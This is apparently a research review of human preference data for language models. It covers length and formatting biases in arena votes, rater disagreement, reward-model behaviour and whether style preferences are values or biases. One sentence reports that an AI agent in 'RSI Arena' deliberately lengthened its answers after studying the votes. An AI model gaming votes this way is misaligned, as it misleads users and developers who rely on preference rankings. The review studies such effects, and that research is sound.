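Community Alignment has no such feature. The regression already adjusts for word count, so these figures do not measure the effect of length itself. They may reflect whether a reply is complete. Alternatively, the adjustment may be too simple, because it treats an increase from 10 to 60 words like one from 510 to 560, while the French arena data suggest that extra length matters much more among short answers. The smaller figures may also be due to chance, as only 7 of LMArena's 22 features clearly predicted votes.

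For PRISM, Chen and colleagues estimated the association with length directly by comparing ratings of answers to the same prompt, using 29,347 answers from 1,396 participants. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, a larger difference than for any other feature they measured, including relevance to the prompt (3.69). The typical answer had only 57 words, so many of the longer ones probably contained information that the shorter ones lacked. Participants' comments suggest the same, since at least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point and 7% asked for a shorter one.

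Later in the conversations, participants rated two answers from the same model, and longer answers still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. Differences between models cannot explain this result, but differences in the answers' content could. Participants also tended to describe longer answers as more factual. Nobody checked whether they were, so the longer answers may have been better, or participants may have trusted them because of their length, as Steyvers and colleagues found with long explanations.

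Expertise seems to weaken the preference for length without removing it. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues measured how much more often each chose the more verbose answer than the less verbose one, as a share of all pairs. The difference was 30 to 32 percentage points for experts, 37 for non-experts and 38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Since the answers were the same, the gaps between these figures must come from the judges. The equivalent figure on arena data was 16 points, but arena voters did not necessarily care less about length, because the measure also depends on how often the two answers differ in length.

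### How the choice of answers can create consensus

Raters can express a preference only about ways in which the answers differ. If both models recommend cheap hotels, nobody can vote for an expensive one. Movva and colleagues call the differences in a dataset its "measurable preferences", which they can study without any votes. They call the differences that predict which answer raters choose the dataset's "expressed preferences".

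PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the method of producing answers affects the ways they differ. Annotators in both datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models at a high temperature, which makes wording more random, and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model and were meant to express different values. They differed more in content, such as practical steps versus changes of mindset, or luxury versus budget travel.

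Suppose everyone picks the better-formatted of two otherwise equal travel plans 90% of the time. Suppose also that when the plans differ in price, half of the people always pick the one with luxury hotels and half always pick the one with cheap hotels. Two people chosen at random will then agree, on average, on 82% of the pairs of plans that differ in formatting (0.9² + 0.1²) and on 50% of those that differ in price.

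| Pairs differing in formatting | Pairs differing in price | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 90% | 53% | 0.06 |

The people and their tastes are the same in every row. A dataset moves towards the first row when its answers come from many models with similar views but different styles, and readers could then mistake the high agreement for evidence that people want the same things from AI.

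Asking for diverse answers can create a misleading consensus. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers because they were irrelevant, not out of hostility to the environment. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer told them to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

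Filtering the choices afterwards also raises agreement. The Reddit data include only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, which leaves out the contested ones. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most and discarded pairs where even those differed widely. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, is 0.89 for the filtered data, which overstates how closely the original raters agreed.

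### English and multilingual judgements

HelpSteer3 also provides a comparison between languages. It contains more than 40,000 pairs, about a fifth of them in 13 languages other than English. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English judgements and another on the multilingual ones, starting from the same version of Meta's Llama. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles.

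| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | English model picks correctly | Multilingual model picks correctly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Verbose | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Verbose | Verbose | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Verbose | Verbose with Markdown | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The two models are equally accurate when the right and wrong answers have the same style. Making the wrong answer verbose lowers the English model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by only 6.4. Adding Markdown to the wrong answer lowers their accuracy by 7.5 and 4.0 points, respectively.

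The two sets of judgements differ in more than language, so they don't show that English speakers care more about style. Scale AI managed the English raters and a company called Translated managed the others, who made more cautious judgements and were told to penalise answers in the wrong language. Many of the prompts came from different sources, and the multilingual answers were shorter. The amount of data is a less likely explanation. A model trained only on the English science subset, which is smaller than the multilingual one, got 70.1% of RM-Bench's hard pairs right, against 80.0% for the multilingual model.

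Instructions to raters may matter more than language. The model trained only on judgements of code scored 52.2% on the hard pairs, the lowest of the subsets tested, and the raters had been told to consider comments and coding style. French speakers on Compar:IA also favoured longer answers and bold text, so these preferences are not confined to English. Separating the effect of language from that of other differences between the datasets would require the same rating company to collect judgements on translated versions of the same pairs.

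Training with the English reward model nevertheless led to higher scores on some popular tests. A language model trained with it rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, while one trained with the multilingual reward model scored 69.8. The language model that judges Arena Hard may have been responding partly to style, but the English reward model was also better at recognising correct answers on the JudgeBench benchmark.

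### Twenty-one categories of preference

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) see more uniformity in votes like these. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* claims that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. The researchers gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena and the voters' choices, and asked it to suggest why each winner had won. It produced 4,469 different reasons, which they grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

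Clarity was GPT-4o's most common reason for why an answer won, appearing in 48% of pairs, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). As a check, 50 people saw some of the pairs, learned which answer had won and selected likely reasons from a list. They chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time.

The check shows that GPT-4o's reasons are plausible, but the 50 people who did it had not cast the votes. A voter could have chosen an answer for its bold headings, while GPT-4o and these 50 people would attribute the choice to clarity. The 89% is the share of GPT-4o's reasons that fit into the 21 categories. It does not measure how many votes the categories can predict or how similar the voters are.

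Movva and colleagues' results also suggest that a short list of features can describe many choices. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets. But people can use the same few criteria and want opposite things. Thoroughness and conciseness are both among the 21 categories, so the scheme would fit two people perfectly even if they always disagreed about length. Measuring how often that happens requires several people to judge the same pair of answers.

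## Disagreement between raters of the same pair

Most pairs in an arena get only one vote, so the votes show the average preference for length but not how many people share it. If the longer answer wins 60% of the votes, every voter could be choosing it six times out of ten, or 60% of voters could always be choosing it and 40% always choosing the shorter one.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this. Forced choices from anonymous raters identify only the average preference for a pair. If the votes split evenly, the raters may all be choosing at random, they may belong to two camps with fixed, opposite tastes, or they may have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. No statistical method can distinguish these cases using only such votes.

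Asking a second person about the same pair doesn't settle the matter either. In both of the crowds above, two voters picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking the same person twice does settle it, because a voter with a slight lean would repeat their choice only 52% of the time, while a voter with a fixed taste would always repeat it. Saravanan and colleagues express this as

D_different − D_same = τ / 2

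where D_different is how often two people disagree, D_same is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice, and τ measures how much people's lasting preferences vary. The difference is zero in the crowd of slight leaners and 48 points in the crowd with fixed tastes. The proof assumes that the second judgement is a fresh one. Real raters may remember what they chose and repeat it to be consistent, which would look like a lasting taste.

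Even without repeated judgements, several raters per pair reveal which pairs people disagree about and how those answers differ.

### Voters compared with fact-checkers

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS compared arena voters with students who fact-checked the answers, and presented this as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. The agreement rates varied depending on which model GPT-4-Turbo was paired with.

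| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Voters and student 1 | Voters and student 2 | The two students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

They put the gap between voter–student and student–student agreement at 5 to 10 points, but it depends heavily on the opponent. The gap averages about 14 points for the Llama battles and 1 point for the GPT-3.5 battles, where one student agreed with the voters more often than with the other student. They attributed the gap to missed factual errors, which may account for the Llama result, but the GPT-3.5 gap is so small that there is little to explain.

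Agreement with someone who has checked the facts is better evidence of quality than agreement between two hurried readers. However, GPT-4 matched the voters' choices in 75.6% of cases for both opponents, about as often as the students did. GPT-4 favours long answers when judging, so a judge can match the voters this often despite a known stylistic bias. Much of the agreement may also come from everyone's preference for the stronger model, as the first calculation of kappa for these battles suggested.

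Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how researchers count ties. According to *Style Over Substance* (2023), one widely cited figure of about 80% agreement between language models and crowd workers falls to about 60% when the calculation includes ties and inconsistent judgements.

Careful raters can also disagree widely. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students and gave them unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated the thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. Across these qualities and four pairs of models, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. For writing style alone, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.20.

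This makes careless votes hard to remove. A site that discards voters who disagree with the rest would also discard thoughtful people with unusual tastes. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each voter ranks the models, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously published only combined ones. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs. For each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the public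 version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |

The 39% is the share of pairs with at least one dissenter, not how often two raters disagree. A panel of four is more likely to include a dissenter than a panel of three. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of preferring one answer, four raters would be unanimous only 41% of the time. Raters disagreed strongly on at least one pair in ten, where one rater thought the first answer was clearly better and another thought the second was.

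Three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed. They recorded the likely causes, and a pair could have more than one. The table shows the most common causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
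| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

In one MultiPref example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Either could suit a particular reader, so the raters' disagreement doesn't mean that one of them made a mistake.

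Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most disagreements and rater error causes fewer. Their coding only partly supports this. With 50 pairs, the 38% figure for verbosity has a 95% interval of about 26% to 52%. They also coded only disputed pairs, so their table does not show how often answers differ in length when raters agree. If a similar share of undisputed pairs had one long and one short answer, verbosity would explain little of the disagreement. The raters also judged each pair only once, so some disagreements may come from people who would have chosen differently the next day.

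MultiPref had two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts rate each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, though this disagreement is less severe than it sounds because raters could also choose a tie. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Even unanimous agreement within a small group can therefore reflect who is in the group.

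### An average taste for length, with many exceptions

MultiPref raters favoured long answers on average but often disagreed about them. Findeis and colleagues found a 37-point margin for longer answers among the dataset's non-expert raters. If every pair had a longer and a shorter answer, that margin would give the longer one about 68% of the votes. Two raters who each chose the longer answer at that rate, with nothing else affecting their choice, would still disagree on 43% of pairs (2 × 0.685 × 0.315).

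The same average preference can arise in several ways. Most people might always want more detail while a minority always wants less. Everyone might want detail about a medical condition and brevity about a necklace, but disagree about the questions in between. Or people might have only a weak preference and choose inconsistently. The first possibility has some support in the case of formatting, since Movva and colleagues' estimates imply that about 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists.

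Content-fixed pairs help distinguish shared tastes from divided ones, because raters who agree on them must be agreeing mostly about style. The rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues published imply that any two of their three raters made the same choice about 61% of the time for structure and 44% for length, though tie votes make these figures rough. The raters seem to have shared a taste for structure strong enough to produce agreement by itself, while their preference for the shorter answer was weak or divided.

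### How combined scores hide the disputes

Averaging can hide large disagreements. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref separately by the experts' choices and the crowd workers' choices, and got the same order. The individual disagreements had mostly cancelled out. Changing the group of raters still moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, so models with similar win rates could easily have swapped places. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one model would change rank on a leaderboard of six, 86% on one of ten and more than 99% on one of twenty.

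Developers use a reward model to score one answer at a time, so it does not average over thousands of votes in this way. They often train it on the majority choice for each pair, which gives a three-to-two split the same training label as a unanimous vote. The Bradley–Terry formula also gives each answer a single score. It can represent a dispute only by giving both answers nearly equal scores, as it would for two answers that everyone finds equally good.

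Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models gave closer scores to the two answers in a disputed pair. One of their models, trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the winning answer 1.57 points above the losing one when raters agreed on a winner. The gap was 1.22 points for disputed pairs, 1.34 for those where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when raters agreed on a tie. The model therefore scored disputed pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

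Researchers also tested whether the gap in reward-model scores could identify strongly disputed pairs. Two leading reward models did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.40. Surprisingly, training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's did not help, even though training on conflicting choices should make a model less certain.

LLM judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so less often for disputed pairs, in 57.3% of them compared with 64.6% of agreed pairs. An automatic test that uses such a judge treats a preference for a long answer as shared by everyone, even when people disagree about it.

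Zhang and colleagues instead propose a reward model that predicts both an answer's average score and how much raters will differ. An answer that half the raters love and half dislike gets a middling average with a wide spread, while a mediocre answer gets the same average with a narrow spread. Trained on every rater's choices, the model predicted MultiPref preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.46, but was still far from reliable.

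### A worked example of shared and divided tastes

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a preference for style could change agreement. They don't measure the size of that effect in any real dataset.

Suppose one answer in each pair has better substance, which raises the log-odds of choosing it by 0.5. Each rater then picks it with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Two raters agree if they both pick it or both miss it:

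0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53

With a coin toss as the benchmark, kappa is 0.06.

Suppose one answer in each pair also has an attractive style, which raises every rater's log-odds of choosing it by 1.0. Style is independent of substance, so the better answer has the attractive style in half the pairs.

| | Log-odds for the better answer | Votes for the better answer | Two raters agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
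| Better answer has the style | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | 82% | 70% |
| Worse answer has the style | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 38% | 53% |
| Average | – | 60% | 62% |

From the first set of votes to the second, agreement rises from 53% to 62% and kappa from 0.06 to 0.23, but the share of votes for the better answer falls from 62% to 60%. The second set is therefore slightly worse, but a researcher who used kappa to measure quality would think it was much better.

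The result is different if some raters dislike the style as strongly as the others like it. The next table adds two such crowds. It also shows how often one rater would make the same choice twice, and how often the majority of 101 randomly chosen raters would pick the better answer.

| Raters' taste in style | Two raters agree | Kappa | One rater agrees with themselves | Votes for the better answer | Majority picks the better answer |
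|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No effect | 53% | 0.06 | 53% | 62% | 99% |
| All like it | 62% | 0.23 | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% like it, 20% dislike it | 55% | 0.11 | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Half like it, half dislike it | 52% | 0.04 | 62% | 60% | 98% |

Individual votes are equally accurate in the last three rows, yet agreement ranges from 52% to 62%. The crowd that agrees most also has the least accurate majority vote. When everyone likes the style, most raters choose the worse answer whenever it has that style, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more certain. When raters are evenly divided on the style, their preferences cancel out and the majority nearly always picks the better answer.

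With an 80–20 split, the attractive style still wins 63% of the votes, but two raters agree on only 55% of pairs. So a clear average preference can add very little to agreement when a sizeable minority has the opposite taste.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that style is independent of substance. If the better answer had the attractive style in 80% of pairs and everyone liked that style, agreement would be 67% and the better answer would get 73% of the votes, compared with 62% if style had no effect. Following style would then help an individual who can barely judge the substance, but it would still hurt a large crowd, whose majority would pick the better answer in about 80% of pairs instead of 99%.

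### Attempts to estimate the inflation

No published study appears to have measured how much a shared taste for style raises agreement between people. The closest evidence comes from the automatic test AlpacaEval, for which four paid raters judged each of about 650 pairs. According to the *AlpacaEval* project page, one rater matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time.

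The comparison between these figures is misleading because people choose less consistently than a fixed rule, which makes length seem to explain nearly all the agreement. The raters chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. If each rater had independently chosen the longer answer with a 64% probability on every pair, with no other reason for choosing, the length rule would have matched the majority 70% of the time and a single rater would have matched the majority only 56% of the time.

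By this estimate, a uniform preference for longer answers accounts for about 6 of the 16 points by which the raters' agreement exceeded chance. The estimate could be too low, because length probably influences votes more in some pairs than in others, which would produce more agreement. It could also overstate how much length inflated agreement, because some of the longer answers were presumably better.

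Researchers have made more direct estimates for LLM judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose between answers for which they already had trusted verdicts. The judges were five small models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.21. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

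n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, this gives about 3.5. Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports an effective size of 2.18 for a panel of nine. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

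In the worked example, the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.20 when all of them like the style, so by the same formula ten raters provide as much information as 3.6 independent ones. When half like the style and half dislike it, the correlation is zero and ten raters provide as much information as ten independent ones. These results do not show that human raters resemble LLM judges, because the size of the style effect in the example was invented and the studies of LLM judges measure shared errors of every kind, including those on difficult questions.

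Common instructions can also raise agreement. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that language models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 when each model wrote its own marking criteria, and about 0.59 when all used identical criteria. Human raters usually work from the same instructions too, so a study of style would need to keep the instructions constant.

### Data for a better estimate

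An estimate for people needs several raters per pair, many judgements from each rater, and a record of who made which choice. Few datasets have all three. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, as Jha points out, and the public version of HelpSteer2 contains combined scores without the raters' identities.

MultiPref is more suitable. Its 189 raters judged an average of 225 pairs each, enough for a rough estimate of how each person responds to length and formatting. Community Alignment may also be suitable. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts and that the median annotator completed 26 conversations. The dataset's answers were meant to express different values, however, so they may differ less in style than ordinary answers do.

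With such data, researchers could add a style coefficient for each rater to a model of the votes. They could then predict agreement with the estimated coefficients and again with all of them set to zero. The difference between the two predictions would be the contribution of style to agreement. But these coefficients, like those in arena style control, could include the effect of better content.

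An experiment could avoid this problem by varying style at random. Researchers would start with pairs in which experts had identified the better answer, then write a plain and a formatted version of each answer with the same content. Some raters would see two plain answers. Others would see one plain and one formatted, with the formatting randomly assigned to the better or the worse answer. Researchers could then compare agreement in the two groups to measure how much formatting inflates it, and use the experts' verdicts to check whether accuracy rose or fell as well.

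If the effect were as large as in the worked example, where agreement rises from 53% to 62%, about 500 pairs with two raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Having some raters judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help separate lasting differences in taste from inconsistency. Letting raters declare a tie would identify those who have no preference and would otherwise have to guess.

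## Whether a shared preference for style is a value or a bias

Randomly varying the formatting of answers would show how much formatting raises agreement among voters, but not whether voters are right to care about it. Researchers who accept the same result could still disagree about whether a liking for headings is a taste to respect or an error to correct. To settle this, they would need to know why people prefer the style and whether those people would still prefer it if they knew more.

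### Readers may simply like it

The voters are also the readers, and the best level of detail and layout depends on the reader. Researchers who call a preference for lists a bias may only be replacing the readers' taste with their own. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction for structure left reward models choosing structured answers less often than people did.

Experts have stylistic preferences too. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected ratings from 73 experts on about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity and readability. The study treats these differences as matters of preference, separate from correctness. If people who can read code well still care how it looks, then people don't care about presentation only because they lack the knowledge to judge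 content.

Anyone who wants to override such a preference also needs a justification. Philosophers and economists have proposed counting only "laundered" preferences, which are corrected for mistakes, or ignoring choices people make under conditions such as addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that one cannot tell from a list of preferences which ones to remove. Choosing them requires a separate judgement about what is good for people.

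This objection applies to tastes but not to mistakes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference is not the most basic fact about what someone wants. They also point out that raters in RLHF mostly judge how good an answer is as an answer, such as how helpful or truthful it is. If a voter chooses a long answer about tax because they think it is more accurate, but it is wrong, the choice is a mistake by the voter's own standard.

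A vote does not include the voter's reason, which makes a value hard to tell from a bias. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from HelpSteer2 in which someone typed the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both models politely said they did not understand, and the rater preferred the longer reply. The rater explained that the shorter reply, which asked for the question in English, seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, the vote would look like a preference for detail, and a reward model trained on it could learn to favor longer replies rather than kinder ones.

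### What highlighting does for learners

Formatting can also measurably help readers. Educational psychologists use the term signalling for highlighting the relevant parts of a text or its organisation, for instance with headings. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege and colleagues combined 103 experiments on signalling, with 12,201 participants. Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German review for teachers, summarises the results.

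The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Transfer means applying what one has learned to a new problem.

| Outcome | Effect of signalling (g) |
|---|---:|
| Remembering the material | 0.53 |
| Transfer | 0.33 |
| Lower mental load | 0.25 |
| Motivation | 0.13 |
| Longer study time | 0.30 |
| Remembering, headings and bold words in text only | 0.71 |
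| Transfer, headings and bold words in text only | 0.35 |

A g of 0.53 means about 70% of people who studied highlighted material remembered more than the average person who studied plain material. Headings and bold words, the kinds of signal AI models use most, helped even more, although the transfer figure for them is based on only nine comparisons.

Other reviews also find a benefit. The *Data for meta-analysis* record describes 27 studies of signals that link text to pictures, with a correlation of 0.17 between signalling and transfer or comprehension, equivalent to a g of about 0.35. This is close to Schneider and colleagues' figure for transfer. *Is it not too redundant?*, a study of video tutorials, cites a review of five meta-analyses that found a small overall benefit.

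This is good evidence that readers who like headings may be responding to something useful. It does not fully apply to arena votes, as Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge when they use it to interpret the French data. Participants studied one version of a text and then took a test. They did not choose between two versions, so the experiments do not show that people prefer the version that helps them more, or that they prefer it because it helps.

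The experiments also used teaching material written by people who knew which points mattered. An AI model may put the wrong phrase in bold. If a highlighted claim is false, signalling makes the reader more likely to remember the error.

The benefit also varied. Signalling had no detectable effect in mathematics, and making parts of a picture blink seemed to hurt. Most comparisons involved university students who were trying to learn the material, whereas many people ask a chatbot for something they will use once and forget. The research concerns organisation and emphasis, so it doesn't support a preference for longer answers.

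### When length is a reasonable sign of quality

Checking an answer takes time, and an arena voter gains almost nothing from a correct vote. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, choosing it without checking is a sensible way to save effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend understanding many apparent biases as the rational use of limited time and attention, which they call resource rationality.

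A sensible choice for the voter can still be bad for the ranking. The voter saves a few minutes, but the mistake harms people who later choose a model from the leaderboard.

The shortcut works only while good answers are longer than poor ones. Suppose that 80% of good answers are long, and a voter compares a good answer with a poor one. When exactly one of the two is long, the chance that it is the good one depends on how often poor answers are long:

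| Share of poor answers that are long | Chance that the long answer is the good one |
|---:|---:|
| 30% | 90% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

A voter who always picks the long answer is right nine times out of ten in the first row, but only half the time in the third. The voter's habit and the good answers are the same in every row, so the difference comes from the poor answers.

Training on votes moves models down this table. People need effort to write a long, well-organised answer, and they struggle if they know little about the subject. A language model can easily produce one even on subjects it handles poorly. When developers train models to win votes, even a weak model learns to write at length, as one of the AI agents in RSI Arena did deliberately after studying the votes.

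Voters would have to notice that the sign had stopped working before they could stop relying on it. This is hard in arenas because they do not show voters which answer was correct. Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game did learn the results of their choices, but overconfident wording still confused them even after it had become reliable.

A preference that began as a reasonable inference can therefore become a bias even if the people who hold it don't change. To measure how much this has happened, researchers would need to check the answers to a sample of prompts every few months and calculate how often the longer answer was better.

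### When people would choose differently

If voters change their minds after learning more, there is reason to doubt their first choice. One traditional proposal is therefore to satisfy people's informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. Resource rationality leads to a similar rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat a decision as stronger evidence of what someone wants if the person thought about it for longer.

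The rule needs care when applied to style, because a preference that disappears with more time or expertise may have been reasonable for someone who had neither. If experts reject a long explanation, that only shows what suits experts. A preference that disappears once the reader knows the facts, however, probably depended on a false belief. To test whether a beginner's preference is a mistake, researchers should therefore give the beginner the missing facts without changing the beginner's needs.

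Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences only a partial solution, because preferences can change for reasons other than learning. People who read formatted answers every day may come to find plain paragraphs tiresome. Their later taste would be no better informed than their earlier one, so the rule does not determine which to follow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone.

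People can also choose against their own preferences while knowing all the facts. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, but the host cannot tell the two cases apart by watching how much the guest eats.

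They turn this into a model of someone browsing an online platform. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough, and a reflective self decides the rest of the time. The expected number of items the person views, T, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, S, are

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the person still wants more, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, q is the chance that the reflective self still wants another, and p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self. The first term in each formula covers the items the person wants, and the second covers the extra ones they view on impulse. If S would be negative, the person stays away.

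In one of their examples, making items more tempting also makes them more valuable. With W = 1, q = 0.8 and v = 1.2 + p, the formulas give:

| Temptation, p | Items viewed, T | Net benefit, S |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Until p reaches about 0.55, viewing and benefit rise together, so a platform that sees only its viewing figures would rightly think it was helping. Beyond that point, people view more but benefit less, and the platform can't detect the decline from its viewing figures until people leave altogether.

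Arena votes could follow the same course. Training a model to win votes may first turn two-line answers into complete ones, which helps readers. Later it may add headings and compliments to answers that are already complete, which may not help them. The win rate would rise in both stages. The comparison is limited because choosing between two answers is less compulsive than scrolling, and a voter who picks the worse one does not spend more time as a result. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the preferences people hold on reflection are their real ones. That assumption seems fair for eating crisps, but it is the kind of outside judgement that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes.

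### Why consistency is not enough

One might hope to identify real preferences by asking the same people again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose checks of this kind. They list four signs of a genuine preference, drawn from survey research:

- It stays the same over time.
- It does not depend on how researchers word the question.
- It predicts what people do.
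- It fits with their related attitudes.

A choice without these signs may come from someone who has no opinion, or who made one up on the spot.

These checks can change results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. They expect choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer to be more stable than judgements about values.

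A bias can be just as stable as a value. Someone who always assumes that longer answers are more accurate will make the same choice next month or when the question is worded differently, and will rely on long answers in daily life. Ghafouri and colleagues note a similar gap in their method, since a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check even if the researchers meant something else.

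Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that choices alone cannot rule out the theory that people always pick what they least want, and that favouring simpler theories does not help. Researchers who want to separate values from errors therefore have to change what voters know or do and see how their choices respond.

### Four tests

Each explanation predicts a different response to such changes, which suggests four tests.

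| Test | What researchers do | What it means if the preference survives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed content | Compare versions that differ only in style | People were not just choosing the extra information |
| Checked facts | Tell raters which claims are true | The preference did not depend on a false belief about accuracy |
| Disclosure | Tell raters how the style affects people's choices | They accept its influence |
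| Use | Have people use the answers for their purpose, then choose again | The style still seems worth having afterwards |

A preference that passes all four tests has a good claim to be a value. If it fails one, the reason depends on which test it failed. If a preference for length disappears when the content is held constant, people probably wanted the information, which is not a bias. If a preference disappears when raters learn the facts, they had probably been using style as a sign of accuracy. Whether that was reasonable depends on how reliably style indicates accuracy in ordinary use.

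Telling raters about a suspected shared bias is the most direct way to test for it, but the test is easy to get wrong. Raters who hear that headings sway people may avoid the formatted answer just to seem independent. Researchers could measure this reaction by giving another group a similar warning about an influence that does not exist. Only the difference between the groups would be evidence about the real influence.

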